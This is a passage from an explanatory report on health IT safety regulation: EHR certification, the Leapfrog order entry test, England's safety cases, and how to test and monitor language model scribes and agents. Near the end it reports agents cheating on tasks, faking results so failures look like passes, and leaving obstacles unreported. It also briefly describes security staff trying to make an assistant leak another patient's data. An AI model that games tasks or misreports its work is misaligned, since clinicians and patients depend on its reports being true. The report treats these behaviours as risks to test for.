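The 63% of vendors that tested with fewer than 15 users did not violate the certification rules by doing so, because 15 was only a recommendation. Vendors were required to state their design process, but a third had not. All 41 were certified anyway, so the certifying bodies were at fault as well as the vendors.

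Later in 2015, ONC required usability tests of each capability to include at least ten users. Ten users are enough to reveal a problem that affects most people, but they can miss a rarer one. If a screen leads one doctor in ten to make an error, there is a 35% chance that none of the ten test users will make it. If it misleads one doctor in 100, the chance is 90%, yet such an error would be common in a hospital that handles thousands of orders a day.

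In the later simulation, published as *A usability and safety analysis of electronic health records* (2018), Ratwani, Savage and colleagues tested systems in use at four health systems, two with Epic and two with Cerner, then its main competitor. At each site, 12 to 15 emergency physicians completed the same six tasks, ordering scans, laboratory tests and drugs. On some tasks, the average time differed ninefold between sites and the number of clicks eightfold. Depending on the site, between 16.7% and 50% of the physicians made an error when ordering a steroid taper, a course in which the dose falls in steps.

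Each site had so few physicians that those percentages represent about two errors at the best site and six or seven at the worst, so chance could explain much of the gap. But even the best result is bad, since one physician in six got the order wrong on a certified product. The sites had also configured their software differently, and a vendor's laboratory test would not have covered those configurations.

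### How eClinicalWorks passed

Certification can also fail when a vendor prepares for the test instead of building what the test is meant to check. In May 2017, eClinicalWorks, one of the largest vendors of EHRs to doctors' offices, agreed to pay $155 million to settle a federal lawsuit. The Justice Department alleged that the company had hidden from its certifying body that its software did not meet the certification requirements.

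Certified software had to use standard drug codes, which let a pharmacy's computer identify exactly which drug a doctor has prescribed. A compliant product would look up the code for any drug in a complete database. According to the Justice Department, eClinicalWorks typed the 16 codes that the test required directly into its software, so the product could pass without being able to look up other codes. The department also alleged that the software did not reliably record imaging orders or check for drug interactions.

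The government's legal argument depended on the subsidy because doctors had collected HITECH payments for using a certified product. If the certification was false, their claims for payment were false too, and the company had caused those false claims. The company settled before trial, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

The certifying body did not uncover the problem. Brendan Delaney, a technician who had worked with the software for New York City, started the lawsuit. A test with a small, fixed set of known questions is easy to cheat on, and someone using the real product may be the first to notice the cheating. The case involves only one vendor, so it is weak evidence of how common cheating was, but it shows that certification did not guarantee even a basic function.

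### Labels for predictive tools

In December 2023, ONC added a different requirement for tools that predict things such as a patient's risk of sepsis. It was part of a rule that ONC's *HTI-1 Overview Fact Sheet* (2023) describes as dealing partly with "algorithm transparency". From January 2025, certified software that offered such a tool had to give users access to 31 source attributes, which are facts about the tool's purpose, data, testing and limits. People often call the resulting label a model card.

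According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the label's attributes included who had built and paid for the tool, which patients it was for, what data it had learned from, how well it performed and how the vendor would monitor it. A hospital could use a sepsis model's label to check whether the developer had tested the model on patients like the hospital's own. The vendor also had to manage the tool's risks, for example by looking for ways it could fail.

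Source attributes don't measure usability. A label can show that a sepsis model catches 80% of cases without showing whether nurses notice its alert. The label also carries no minimum performance requirement, and for some attributes, such as results from testing on outside data, the vendor could indicate that it had no information.

The requirement applied only to tools that the certified vendor supplied, but 85% of hospitals with generative AI had tools from third parties. It could cover a language model that recommended a treatment, but probably not an ambient scribe that only drafted notes.

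### What ONC removed in 2026

In December 2025, ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025) proposed removing 34 of the 60 criteria in ONC's certification program, including safety-enhanced design. The final rule, known as HTI-5, came out on October 26, 2026. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that ONC removed 14 criteria, revised seven and left 39 unchanged. ONC also removed the source attributes for predictive tools and the risk management requirement that went with them.

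ONC kept safety-enhanced design, but apparently in a much weaker form. Pennic lists usability among the preserved baselines. *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter that cites Pennic's report, adds that attestation will replace summative testing. A vendor would declare that it had followed the required design practices instead of testing the finished product on users and reporting the results.

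If that account is right, the part of the criterion that outsiders could check is gone. Ratwani and colleagues could identify the vendors that had tested no physicians only because the test reports were public. A hospital can't learn much from a signed declaration, and the eClinicalWorks case shows that declarations can be false.

GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by Congress's audit office, gives the effective date as December 28, 2026, with a few changes taking effect on January 1. By December 28, the source attributes will have been mandatory for just under two years.

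ONC mainly argued that the requirements were not worth their cost. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC proposed removing safety-enhanced design because vendors had widely adopted the underlying practices, few people used the published results and the administrative costs were no longer worthwhile. ONC made a similar case against source attributes, saying that clinicians rarely opened the labels while treating patients and that the cost of complying discouraged investment. It also thought that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and for federal rules against discrimination.

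In its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC argues that the cuts will give vendors more time to work on what their customers need and make it easier for new companies to enter the market. It expects savings worth $1.55 billion, roughly the present value of saving $108.1 million a year forever at a 7% discount rate. This figure covers the whole rule, so it doesn't show how much the labels or the usability tests cost.

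The EHR Association (2026), the vendors' trade group, said it was still evaluating the rule but was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations and dropped some proposals that had worried it.

Critics think ONC considered the wrong readers when it proposed removing the labels. Nonalgorithmic accepts that few clinicians read them at the bedside, but argues that their main readers were the hospital staff who choose, approve and monitor predictive tools. A large majority of commenters opposed the removal, some for this reason. The law firm Nelson Mullins (2025) called the requirements narrow but said they were among the only federal transparency rules for AI in health care. Many predictive tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, so ONC's suggestion that the FDA will handle safety does not apply to them.

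The critics have the better argument about who the labels were for. A hospital committee might read a label once, before buying a tool that then affects thousands of patients, so low viewing by clinicians is weak evidence that the label was useless. But Nonalgorithmic gives no figures on how often committees used the labels or changed a decision because of them, so it is hard to know how much hospitals have lost.

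ONC's treatment of privacy and security is also hard to reconcile with its decision on AI. It had proposed removing all the privacy and security criteria, then kept them after providers warned that they would otherwise have to check for themselves whether a product had these protections. Gayed reports that small and rural providers were the most worried because they have the least power to negotiate contracts. The same reasoning applies to predictive tools. A small hospital can at least log in to check whether the software requires a second password, but it can't work out what data a vendor used to train a model.

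Vendors may still publish the information voluntarily. Drummond Group, which certifies health software, notes in *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification* that removing a criterion ends the formal testing but does not remove the capability. Nonalgorithmic suggests that hospitals write the 31 attributes into their purchase agreements and ask for them again whenever the vendor updates the model. This should work for a large health system. A small clinic could copy the wording, but its vendor may refuse the terms.

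Because few people read the usability reports, one could conclude either that the tests were a waste of money or that ONC should have set a pass mark so that buyers wouldn't need to read the reports. ONC's own evidence doesn't show which is right, because tests that no product could fail reveal little about what stricter tests would do.

### What a standard for language models would measure

A usability standard for language models should focus on review, because vendors and hospitals rely on users to catch errors. The most important measure is the share of serious errors that users correct before they sign or approve the model's output. If a fraction *e* of drafts contains a serious error and users correct a fraction *c* of those errors, then a fraction *e* × (1 − *c*) of signed notes still contains one. A vendor can lower this fraction by making the model more accurate or by making its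 errors easier to spot.

Suppose a hospital is willing to accept a serious error in one signed note in 100. The share of errors that reviewers must catch depends on how many the drafts contain:

| Drafts with a serious error | Errors that reviewers must catch |
|---|---|
| 2% | 50% |
| 5.3% (as at UC Davis) | 81% |
| 10% | 90% |

The next measure is the time it takes to verify a draft note. Nearly anyone could catch most errors by replaying the recording of the whole visit, but no clinic has time for that. If checking a draft properly takes longer than writing the note, clinicians will stop using the tool or stop checking its drafts.

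Showing sources serves both goals. A scribe might let the clinician click on a dose and hear the moment when she said it. If a standard required only such links, a vendor could comply with ones that are slow or lead to the wrong passage. A standard should therefore measure how long users take to find the evidence for a statement and whether the evidence supports it.

A test for an ambient scribe could work like this:

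1. The testers recruit 20 clinicians of the kind who will use the scribe, none of whom works for the vendor.
2. Each clinician sees nine actors playing patients, for about ten minutes each. She writes three of the notes herself and the scribe drafts the other six.
3. The testers count the serious errors in the scribe's drafts. They then plant one more in three of each clinician's six drafts: a wrong dose, an examination that never happened and a missing diagnosis.
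4. At the end of the session, the clinician reviews and signs the drafts, with no more time than a normal clinic would allow. She knows that drafts can contain errors but not that the testers have added any.

The scribe passes if the clinicians correct at least 54 of the 60 planted errors and take no longer per note to review drafts than to write their own.

The pass mark of 54, or 90%, is higher than the 81% in the table to allow for luck. A scribe has about a 5% chance of passing if reviewers would catch 81% of its errors in the long run, and a 97% chance if they would catch 95%. These figures assume that each error is an independent trial, which is only roughly true because some clinicians are more careful than others. The testers could set a lower mark for a scribe whose drafts contain fewer serious errors.

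Many current products might fail. Reviewers in the speech recognition study removed about 88% of clinically significant errors, and a scribe with reviewers that good would pass slightly less than 40% of the time. The physicians in Biro's study caught closer to 30%, and at that rate a scribe would have practically no chance of passing. If every product failed, the hospital would have to either reconsider how much error it can accept or stop relying on review as its main safeguard.

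The test is also somewhat too easy. Half the drafts contain a planted error, whereas in a clinic one draft in 20 might contain an error, and people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare. Testers could plant fewer errors, but they would need many more visits to get a reliable result.

The testers should write new visit scripts for each round, since a vendor that knew the scripts could tune its model to them and repeat the problem with the 16 drug codes. They should also run the scribe themselves, on the version that customers use, which did not happen in Ontario.

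A single full test is manageable, since the visits and notes would take about 45 hours of clinicians' time, plus the actors and testers. But vendors may change their models several times a year, and repeating the full test after every change would be slow and expensive. A reasonable compromise would be to rerun the scribe on recordings of the same visits, count the errors in the new drafts, and bring the clinicians back only if the errors or the review screen had changed noticeably.

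In the equivalent test for an agent, testers would plant wrong actions, such as an order for the wrong patient, and count how many the user stops before they take effect. For a law firm's research assistant, they would plant citations to cases that don't exist or don't support the argument. The pass mark would depend on how much harm a missed error could do and whether anyone could undo it.

Deployers can collect similar figures after a tool is in use by recording what reviewers change. Nonalgorithmic reports that in the Texas part of a Medicare pilot of AI-assisted treatment approval, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the total rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. The reviewers approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not, which shows that they were making real decisions. The figure is not an error rate, since the system may have passed doubtful cases to humans on purpose.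 If clinicians using an AI scribe almost never changed its drafts, the hospital could plant a few errors to find out whether the drafts were accurate or the clinicians weren't reading them.

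## Testing the system as installed

ONC certifies a product before any hospital has set it up. In the gentamicin example, a certified product can still fail to warn the doctor if the hospital has switched off the kidney warning, set its creatinine threshold too high or connected the laboratory's computer incorrectly. To find out whether the warning works in the installed system, someone has to order gentamicin for a fictional patient with failing kidneys.

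### The Leapfrog order entry test

The Leapfrog Group, which surveys American hospitals about safety and publishes the results, has used a test of this kind since 2009. It is the medication safety test that researchers compared with doctors' ratings of their EHRs. Classen, Holmgren and colleagues (2020), in *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems*, and Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product*, describe the procedure:

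1. The hospital downloads 10 to 14 invented patients, each with an age, weight, allergies, diagnoses and laboratory results, and admits them to its live EHR.
2. A clinician who knows the system orders drugs for them. Some of the orders are dangerous, and almost all of those come from real cases in which a similar order injured or killed someone.
3. For each order, the clinician records whether the EHR showed a warning, blocked the order or did nothing.
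4. Other orders are harmless controls. Leapfrog disqualifies a hospital that reports warnings on too many of them.
5. The hospital has six hours to finish, though most need only two or three.
6. Leapfrog's software immediately calculates the score, which is the percentage of dangerous orders that produced a warning or a block. It leaves out drugs that the hospital's doctors cannot order.

Without the control orders, a hospital could get full marks by reporting a warning every time. Leapfrog also draws a slightly different set of orders for each hospital from a larger collection, so nobody can prepare for 16 known drugs, as eClinicalWorks allegedly did. The test can still miss a broken connection to the laboratory. If staff type the imaginary patient's creatinine into the record, the kidney warning may appear even though real laboratory results no longer trigger it.

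### How much hospitals differ

The average score rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018, so the average hospital's EHR still missed about a third of the dangerous orders. Hospitals did well on simple checks and badly on ones that combine several facts about a patient. In 2018 they caught 98.4% of orders for drugs the patient was allergic to, but only 33.2% of orders for drugs that were unsafe given the patient's diagnosis. The number of hospitals taking the test grew from 157 to 1,812 over those years, so the two averages describe different groups. Classen and colleagues also think hospitals that volunteer for a safety test are probably better than the rest. Co and colleagues report more recent averages of around 75%.

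It is less clear how much a higher score protects patients. Co and colleagues cite an earlier study in which each 5% increase in the score was associated with 43% fewer preventable drug injuries. If the 5% means five percentage points, the national rise in scores between 2009 and 2018 would have cut such injuries by nearly three-quarters, which is hard to believe. Hospitals with better scores probably do other things well too.

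Co and colleagues studied Medi-Span, a commercial database of drug facts and rules that hospitals connect to their EHRs to generate warnings. They ran it through one version of the Leapfrog test before installation, then compared the result with the scores of hospitals that used it.

| Dangerous order | Medi-Span as sold | Hospital average, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Drug unsafe at the patient's age | 100% | 22.0% |
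| Drug unsafe with the patient's diagnosis | 100% | 36.1% |
| Duplicate treatment | 100% | 75.0% |
| Drug interaction | 100% | 78.0% |
| Daily dose too high | 100% | 80.4% |
| Drug allergy | 100% | 96.6% |
| Drug given by the wrong route | 50% | 95.3% |
| All orders | 94% | 65.7% |
| Orders that could kill the patient | 100% | 81.2% |

The 94% is not a realistic target. Co and colleagues, two of whom work for the company that sells Medi-Span, tested it outside any EHR with every possible warning switched on. A hospital that switched on every warning would show its doctors so many that they would stop reading them. Some of the gap therefore reflects reasonable decisions to turn off less useful warnings. That is a much weaker excuse for missing orders that could kill the patient, and the average hospital's system missed nearly a fifth of those.

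Other gaps come from missing data. Medi-Span can warn about drugs that harm a fetus, but only if someone has recorded the pregnancy where the software looks for it. Many hospitals struggle to keep that entry up to date. Hospitals did better than the database only on drugs given by the wrong route. Many remove the dangerous option from the order screen, so a doctor cannot, for example, order the cancer drug vincristine as an injection into the spinal canal.

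In 2018, individual hospitals using Medi-Span scored between 24.2% and 100%. Across the three years that Co and colleagues studied, the choice of EHR vendor explained only about 0.1% of the variation in scores, and the four vendors' averages all fell between 62.6% and 65.9%.

Classen and colleagues had found a larger share, 9.9%. Even with a share that small, average scores differed meaningfully by vendor, from 53.4% at hospitals using the worst vendor's product to 67.4% at those using the best. Scores varied even more among hospitals with the same vendor.

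Co and colleagues suggest that vendor matters less now because vendors and hospitals have both improved their systems since installation. The studies' designs may explain as much of the difference. Classen and colleagues covered 30 EHRs over ten years, including some from small vendors. Co and colleagues covered four leading vendors over three years, and three-quarters of their hospitals used the same one. All the hospitals in that study used the same drug database, which removes any advantage a vendor gets from the databases its customers tend to buy. The fall from 9.9% to 0.1% is therefore weak evidence that EHRs have become more alike.

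Neither study measured hospitals' settings directly, and the variation that the choice of vendor doesn't explain partly reflects chance and differences in how staff ran the test. Hospitals under the same ownership provide better evidence. Co and colleagues cite preliminary results from 2024 for a health system whose 16 hospitals all used the same EHR and drug database, yet scored from 26% to 89%. At another system, with 17 hospitals, scores ranged from 69% to 93%. A health system that tests only its main hospital may know very little about the protection at its other hospitals.

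### Publishing the scores

Hospitals seem to improve when Leapfrog publishes an unflattering result. *Association of Hospital Public Quality Reporting With Electronic Health Record Medication Safety* (Holmgren and Bates, 2021) covers 1,183 hospitals that took Leapfrog's test in both 2017 and 2018. In 2017, a hospital that scored at least 50% received the label "Full Demonstration of Safety Standards", and one just below 50% received "Substantial Demonstration". Hospitals just above and just below the cutoff are probably similar, so the label is the likely reason for any difference in how they behave the next year.

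Hospitals just below the line improved by 8.4 percentage points more than those just above it (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 16.8). The size of the effect is very uncertain, and the estimate from a simpler model was 4.7 points. The clear gains were in basic warnings, such as those for allergies and drug interactions, which are easier to add within a year. Holmgren and Bates found no sign that hospitals had raised their scores by adding needless warnings.

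The study measured test scores, not injuries, and it cannot separate the effect of publicity from the effect of managers reading a disappointing label. Its results are still more encouraging than the history of ONC's published usability reports, which few people read. A Leapfrog score describes one hospital, which can change its settings before the next test.

### Self-assessment in the United States

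Leapfrog's test covers only drug orders. ONC offers hospitals a broader set of checklists called the SAFER guides, short for Safety Assurance Factors for EHR Resilience. The 2025 edition focuses on the most dangerous and most common problems that a change in technology or practice can fix, according to *SAFER Guide 5. Organizational Responsibilities* (2025). Seven guides cover subjects such as identifying patients, following up test results, entering orders, maintaining the system and handling downtime. An eighth collects 16 priority recommendations from the others. The guide to organizational responsibilities now also covers AI, according to ONC's overview, *SAFER Guides*.

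Since 2022, Medicare has required hospitals to attest each year that they have reviewed the SAFER guides. Medcurity, a compliance company, reports in *CMS Tightens Security and SAFER Requirements for Hospitals in 2026* that hospitals must now attest to a full self-assessment using all eight guides. ONC's overview still lists the 2016 edition as the one that counts for Medicare, but the overview may be out of date.

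Under this arrangement, the vendor is accountable for the product through certification, but the hospital assesses its own installation. The guides list useful things to check and recommend tools such as the Leapfrog test. But a hospital could complete every checklist honestly, find that half its kidney warnings are turned off, and not turn them on.

### Safety cases in England

England asks both the manufacturer of a health IT system and the organization that deploys it for a written argument that the system is safe. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains the two standards, which date from 2009 and last changed in 2018. DCB0129 requires the manufacturer to appoint a clinical safety officer, manage the risks to patients and document how it has done so. DCB0160 requires the deploying organization to assess and manage the risks of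 using the system in its own setting.

The vendor and the hospital each keep a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong and what reduces the risk. They also each write a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough for its intended use. For an ambient scribe, both logs might list made-up allergies as a hazard. The vendor could report how often they appeared in its tests and describe the button that plays back the patient's words. The hospital could require clinicians to confirm every new allergy before it enters the record, and check that they do.

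Dividing the work this way makes it harder for both sides to overlook a risk, but each can still rely too much on the other. The vendor may argue that errors are acceptable because clinicians will catch them, while the hospital argues that clinicians will have few to catch because the product is accurate. The two safety cases would then be consistent with each other even if nobody had tested whether clinicians catch the errors.

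NHS bodies are also legally required only to "have regard to" the standards, which is a weaker duty than complying with them. Parliament has since created stricter duties, which can also apply to IT suppliers, but these duties will probably take effect only when NHS England revises the standards. Its consultation on a revision closed on September 11, 2026, according to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management*. Focus groups of manufacturers, care providers and safety officers wanted to keep the standards mandatory but thought the checks on compliance were insufficient. NHS England says the standards do not adequately address AI. It says they have helped identify and reduce risks, but gives no figures on harm prevented.

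England already applies both standards to ambient scribes. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells a hospital or clinic to write its own safety case, hazard log and monitoring plan, and to ask for the supplier's safety case. A pilot may last up to four months, and the supplier must still comply during it. Once the scribe is in use, the hospital or clinic should collect and analyze monitoring data independently of the manufacturer.

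These duties apply whether or not the scribe is a medical device. That became more important in July 2026, when NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026) announced that some scribes would not be regulated as medical devices if they only transcribe, summarize, draft letters or suggest billing and diagnostic codes for a clinician to review. A year earlier, NHS England had planned to require every scribe supplier on its national register to have medical device status. For products now outside device regulation, the two safety cases are among the main safeguards left. The same announcement advises NHS organizations to get contractual rights to monitor the product and audit compliance, including when the supplier updates its AI model.

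England's approach suits language models better than the American one because it makes the deployer explain how its own installation could hurt someone. It may work less well in practice, because suppliers certify themselves for the national register and NHS England checks only that their paperwork is complete. In January 2026, NHS England was still planning to publish example hazard logs and safety cases for scribes during 2026 and 2027, so early adopters had to write their own.

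### Testing a whole language model installation

For a language model, the installed system includes the model version, the deployer's instructions, the documents the software retrieves, and the permissions that determine what the model can read or do. A change to any of these can change the answers, so testing the model alone is not enough.

*Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Scout, an assistant at Duke University's health system that answers clinicians' questions about a patient's record and links each statement to its source. Over 11 months, 2,635 people used it for 80,465 tasks. In April 2026, clinicians testing a discharge summary task found that Scout sometimes misread doses described in prose and added them up wrongly. The totals looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how clinicians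 write such notes could spot the error. No faulty summary had reached a patient's chart. The developers instructed Scout to copy medication details word for word and never calculate doses, first in that task and later for all users.

The other fault lay in the software around the model. Scout uses a second agent to search the record. If that agent failed partway, Scout could in principle write an answer with no evidence behind it, because the software had already done its only check for evidence. The developers moved the check to just before Scout writes its answer. They also added two regression tests, which they run before every release to make sure the fault has not returned. A standard benchmark of the underlying model would probably have missed both faults.

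Permissions need separate tests. Duke's security staff tried to make Scout reveal one patient's data while it was working on another's, and failed. But they found that an earlier, standalone version of Scout relied on the EHR to limit which patients' records a user could see, and didn't enforce those limits itself. The developers fixed that before the wider launch.

Co and colleagues recommend testing AI tools for drug ordering much as Leapfrog tests EHRs. A hospital could extend the idea to a record assistant by inventing patients whose records each contain an important fact that is easy to miss. One record might mention a bad reaction to an anesthetic only in an old letter from another clinic. Another might mention a pregnancy in a nurse's note but not in the problem list. Because the assistant's answers vary, staff would ask for each patient's summary several times and count how often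 it includes the fact. They would also include control patients with no such problems, to detect an assistant that warns about everything. For an agent, they would request an action it has no permission to take and confirm that the software blocks it.

### Retesting after updates

Classen and colleagues advise hospitals to repeat an order entry test at least once a year or after upgrades. A yearly test is too infrequent for a language model, which the vendor may replace at any time. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a more demanding routine at Canvas Medical, an EHR vendor. The company's agent, Hyperscribe, turns audio of a visit into entries in the patient's chart, including medication orders. Clinicians wrote scoring guides for 823 cases, most of them from real visits, and Canvas tests each proposed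 change on all the cases before releasing it.

Over seven versions, the median score rose from 84% to about 95%. Nearly all of that gain came with the fifth version, which used newer models and scored 94.7%. The first four versions differed in their instructions and software, but all scored between 83% and 84%. If changing the model can raise quality this much, it could presumably also lower it, and a deployer that did not retest might not notice.

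Clinicians spent 919 hours on the scoring guides, including their training. Once the cases exist, though, testing each new version costs only about $3,600, because AI models do the scoring. That is probably too much for a small clinic, but a vendor or a large health system could easily afford it.

Canvas staff wrote much of the study, and a vendor's cases cannot represent every customer's settings. The tests also missed some problems that users noticed immediately, such as not being able to stop a recording after pausing it. A deployer should therefore keep a smaller set of its own cases to rerun after each update, and give users an easy way to report problems the cases miss.

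### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a hospital tries a scribe on 300 visits and finds no serious errors. If the scribe made serious errors in 1% of notes, the chance of 300 clean notes would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The hospital can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is no higher than about 1%, but it can't rule out a rate close to that, which would mean about 100 notes with serious errors in every 10,000.

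As a rule of thumb, after *n* tests without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. The rule overstates the limit when there are only a few tests, so the table gives exact figures:

| Tests with no failure | Highest rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Bad notes per 10,000 at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 4,500 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

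Under Duke's rules for Scout, clinicians can save and reuse an instruction, such as one for a discharge summary, but they must test it before sharing it. To share it with a handful of colleagues, they must show more than 85% success for accuracy, completeness and relevance on at least five patients. To share it with up to about 20 people, they must evaluate at least 30 runs.

These tests will catch an instruction that fails often, but they reveal little about rare errors. If an instruction led to a serious error in 5.3% of outputs, the rate among scribes' drafts at UC Davis, there would be a 76% chance of seeing no serious errors in five runs and a 20% chance of seeing none in 30. Duke limits the damage by restricting the number of users. Only two of 752 saved instructions had approval for use across the health system. System-wide use also requires continuing automated checks. Yeh and colleagues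 acknowledge that nobody has independently validated the thresholds. They also lacked a complete record of incidents and did not establish Scout's effect on safety.

Their best accuracy result came from an earlier trial, in which reviewers checked 187 of Scout's statements and found no fabrications. The same caution applies here, because the true rate could still be 1.6% of statements. At that rate, about 15% of ten-statement answers would include a fabrication, assuming that fabrications occur independently.

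Comparing two versions takes even more tests. To have an 80% chance of detecting that an update had doubled the rate of serious errors from 1% to 2%, a hospital would need about 2,300 notes from each version in a simple comparison. Few hospitals will check that many by hand. They could instead focus on difficult cases, where errors are common enough to count, but the results wouldn't give them the error rate in ordinary use.

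### Monitoring and switching off

No practical test can rule out rare errors, so the deployer has to keep checking after launch. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, advise hospitals to decide in advance what level of errors or decline in performance would trigger action, and who would take it. They also recommend asking vendors to disclose any change that might affect safety.

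For example, a hospital might check 100 signed notes a month against recordings and pause the scribe if four or more contain a serious error. If the true rate is 1%, this rule would cause a false alarm in about 2% of months. If an update raised the rate to 5%, the hospital would have a 74% chance of pausing the scribe in the first month. But if the rate only doubled to 2%, the chance would be 14%. An audit of this size can detect a sharp rise in errors quickly, but a smaller rise could go unnoticed for months.

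In 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, which develops shared guidance on AI, published advice on using AI responsibly. According to Joyce and colleagues' summary of the advice, safety events include unsafe recommendations, declining performance and near misses. By that definition, it is a safety event when a scribe gets noticeably worse after an update, even if no patient has been hurt. Yet Joyce and colleagues found no widely adopted procedures for keeping patients safe when hospitals use clinical AI.

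When a tool crosses the threshold, someone must be able to turn it off without disrupting care. Joyce and colleagues recommend preparing a substitute workflow for this. The trade magazine Sleep Review reports similar recommendations, including keeping an inventory of AI tools. Without one, a hospital may not know where a faulty tool is running. Duke logs every use of a saved instruction and the response, so staff can later work out who received answers affected by a fault.

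An EHR is hard to switch off because the whole hospital depends on it. Most hospitals could still turn off an ambient scribe, and their doctors would go back to typing notes. This will become harder if hospitals use the time saved to schedule more patients, or if new doctors never learn to write notes without help. Hospitals could test whether the fallback still works by turning the scribe off for an occasional day.

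Agents are harder to stop safely, because someone might turn one off after it cancels a drug order but before it places the replacement, leaving the patient with neither drug. An agent's log should list unfinished actions so staff can complete or reverse them. The deployer also needs a way to return to the previous version after a bad update. A vendor that runs the model on its own servers may not offer this unless the deployer asks for it in the contract.

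### When the choice of model matters more

The Leapfrog studies suggest that a hospital's own setup affects the safety of its EHR more than its choice of vendor does. This may not be true of agents. Gray Swan, a security startup, reported in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) that agents cheated on tasks in 0.8% of runs with the best model and in 62.8% with the worst.

That is a gap of 62 percentage points, compared with 14 between the best and worst EHR vendors in the study by Classen and colleagues. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the Leapfrog scores come from many hospitals with different settings. Testing each agent as configured by hundreds of deployers would be a closer equivalent, and might shrink some of the differences between models. Setup matters for agents too, since OpenAI substantially reduced unreported obstacles in Codex by adding instructions.

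Even so, a deployer should probably choose the model first and the settings second. Instructions would have to be remarkably good to make an agent that cheats in half its runs as reliable as one that cheats in 1%. A deployer could later switch from a good model to a bad one to save money. Canvas cut its costs by sending simpler steps to smaller models, and its note scores did not fall, but they were not designed to detect cheating.

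Cheating also makes an agent harder to test, because the agent can fake a result and make a failure look like a pass. Testers should check the order in the patient's record or the file on the server rather than rely on the agent's report that it finished the job.

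## Reporting and investigating safety events

Tests and monthly audits miss rare errors, so deployers also need to learn from the errors that occur in use. Suppose a doctor tells a patient with arthritis to keep taking methotrexate once a week. The ambient scribe's draft note lists the dose as once a day, which can be fatal, and the doctor signs it without noticing. A month later, a colleague renews the prescription from the note. A pharmacist spots the mistake and calls to correct it.

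The patient is unharmed, so this is a near miss. But the scribe may be making the same error in other clinics, and the pharmacist's phone call would not prevent it there.

### Reports and investigations

A report records that something went wrong, and investigators try to find out why. In American aviation, different agencies do these two jobs. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Health IT and Patient Safety* (2012), pilots and others can report close calls to a system run by NASA, which removes names and publishes the reports. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents.

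Reporting aviation safety events to NASA is voluntary and confidential. The aviation regulator doesn't use the reports against the people who file them, and it often waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it. Similar protections matter for reporting language model errors, because a doctor who reports an error in a note she signed is admitting that she missed it.

Mandatory reporting is meant to hold organizations accountable for serious events, so it usually comes with less protection. It is also often incomplete. The inspector general of the federal health department (HHS) asked hospitals about 266 cases of harm that an earlier review had found among Medicare patients. Hospitals had failed to record 49% of the cases, and it was unclear whether they had recorded another 16%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by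 hospital surveillance systems*. Staff often had not considered the event to be harm.

Of the 94 events that hospitals recorded, federal or state rules required them to report 15 to an outside body. They reported five of those 15 and voluntarily reported seven of the other 79, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*. Only 12 of the 266 events, or about 5%, are therefore known to have reached anyone outside the hospital. Fifteen events are too few to estimate compliance precisely, but they show that a legal duty doesn't guarantee a report. Hospitals have become better at recording harm, since the inspector general found in 2012 that they missed 86% of events, according to TechTarget.

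### Patient safety organizations

Hospitals have reason not to write down their mistakes, because a patient's lawyer might read them. In 2005 Congress tried to remove this deterrent with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act. The act created patient safety organizations, which collect voluntary reports from hospitals and clinicians, look for patterns and advise on how to prevent a recurrence. According to AHRQ's *Patient Safety Organizations Program*, the law also authorized Common Formats, a standard way to describe an event so that reports from different hospitals can be combined.

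The law calls the protected material "patient safety work product". Under the U.S. Code's *Privilege and confidentiality protections*, courts and agencies cannot subpoena it, a patient's lawyer cannot demand it in a lawsuit, and a journalist cannot get it through a freedom of information request. HHS can fine people who disclose it improperly. *Understanding Patient Safety Organizations*, a guide by the law firm Mitchell Williams, notes a few exceptions, such as evidence of a crime that a court cannot get elsewhere.

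The protection doesn't cover the patient's medical record. If the patient had taken methotrexate daily and been injured, her lawyer could still get the signed note, but not the hospital's protected analysis of how the error got into it. Data that a hospital collects to meet a mandatory reporting rule is also unprotected, according to Relias Media's *AHRQ Clarifies Immunity Provisions of the Patient Safety Act* (2016).

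The protection seems to encourage reporting. One organization, run by ECRI and the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, has gathered more than 8 million reports. But confidentiality makes it harder for others to learn from them. The Institute of Medicine warned that if an organization removes the product's name and version along with the patient's details, nobody can use the reports to find a faulty product. There were already 81 patient safety organizations in 2011, so reports about one fault could also be scattered among many of them.

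### What the Institute of Medicine proposed

ONC had asked the Institute of Medicine how to make health IT safer as the HITECH payments began. The resulting report came out in late 2011. Its committee found that nobody had the authority to collect reports of harm from health IT and act on them, and that vendors had no duty to report deaths or injuries linked to EHRs. It recommended four changes:

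- Vendors would have to report deaths, serious injuries and unsafe conditions.
- Hospitals and clinicians would report voluntarily, with their identities protected.
- Congress would create an independent federal body to analyze the reports and investigate the most important ones.
- If these and the committee's other measures failed, HHS would direct the FDA to regulate EHRs.

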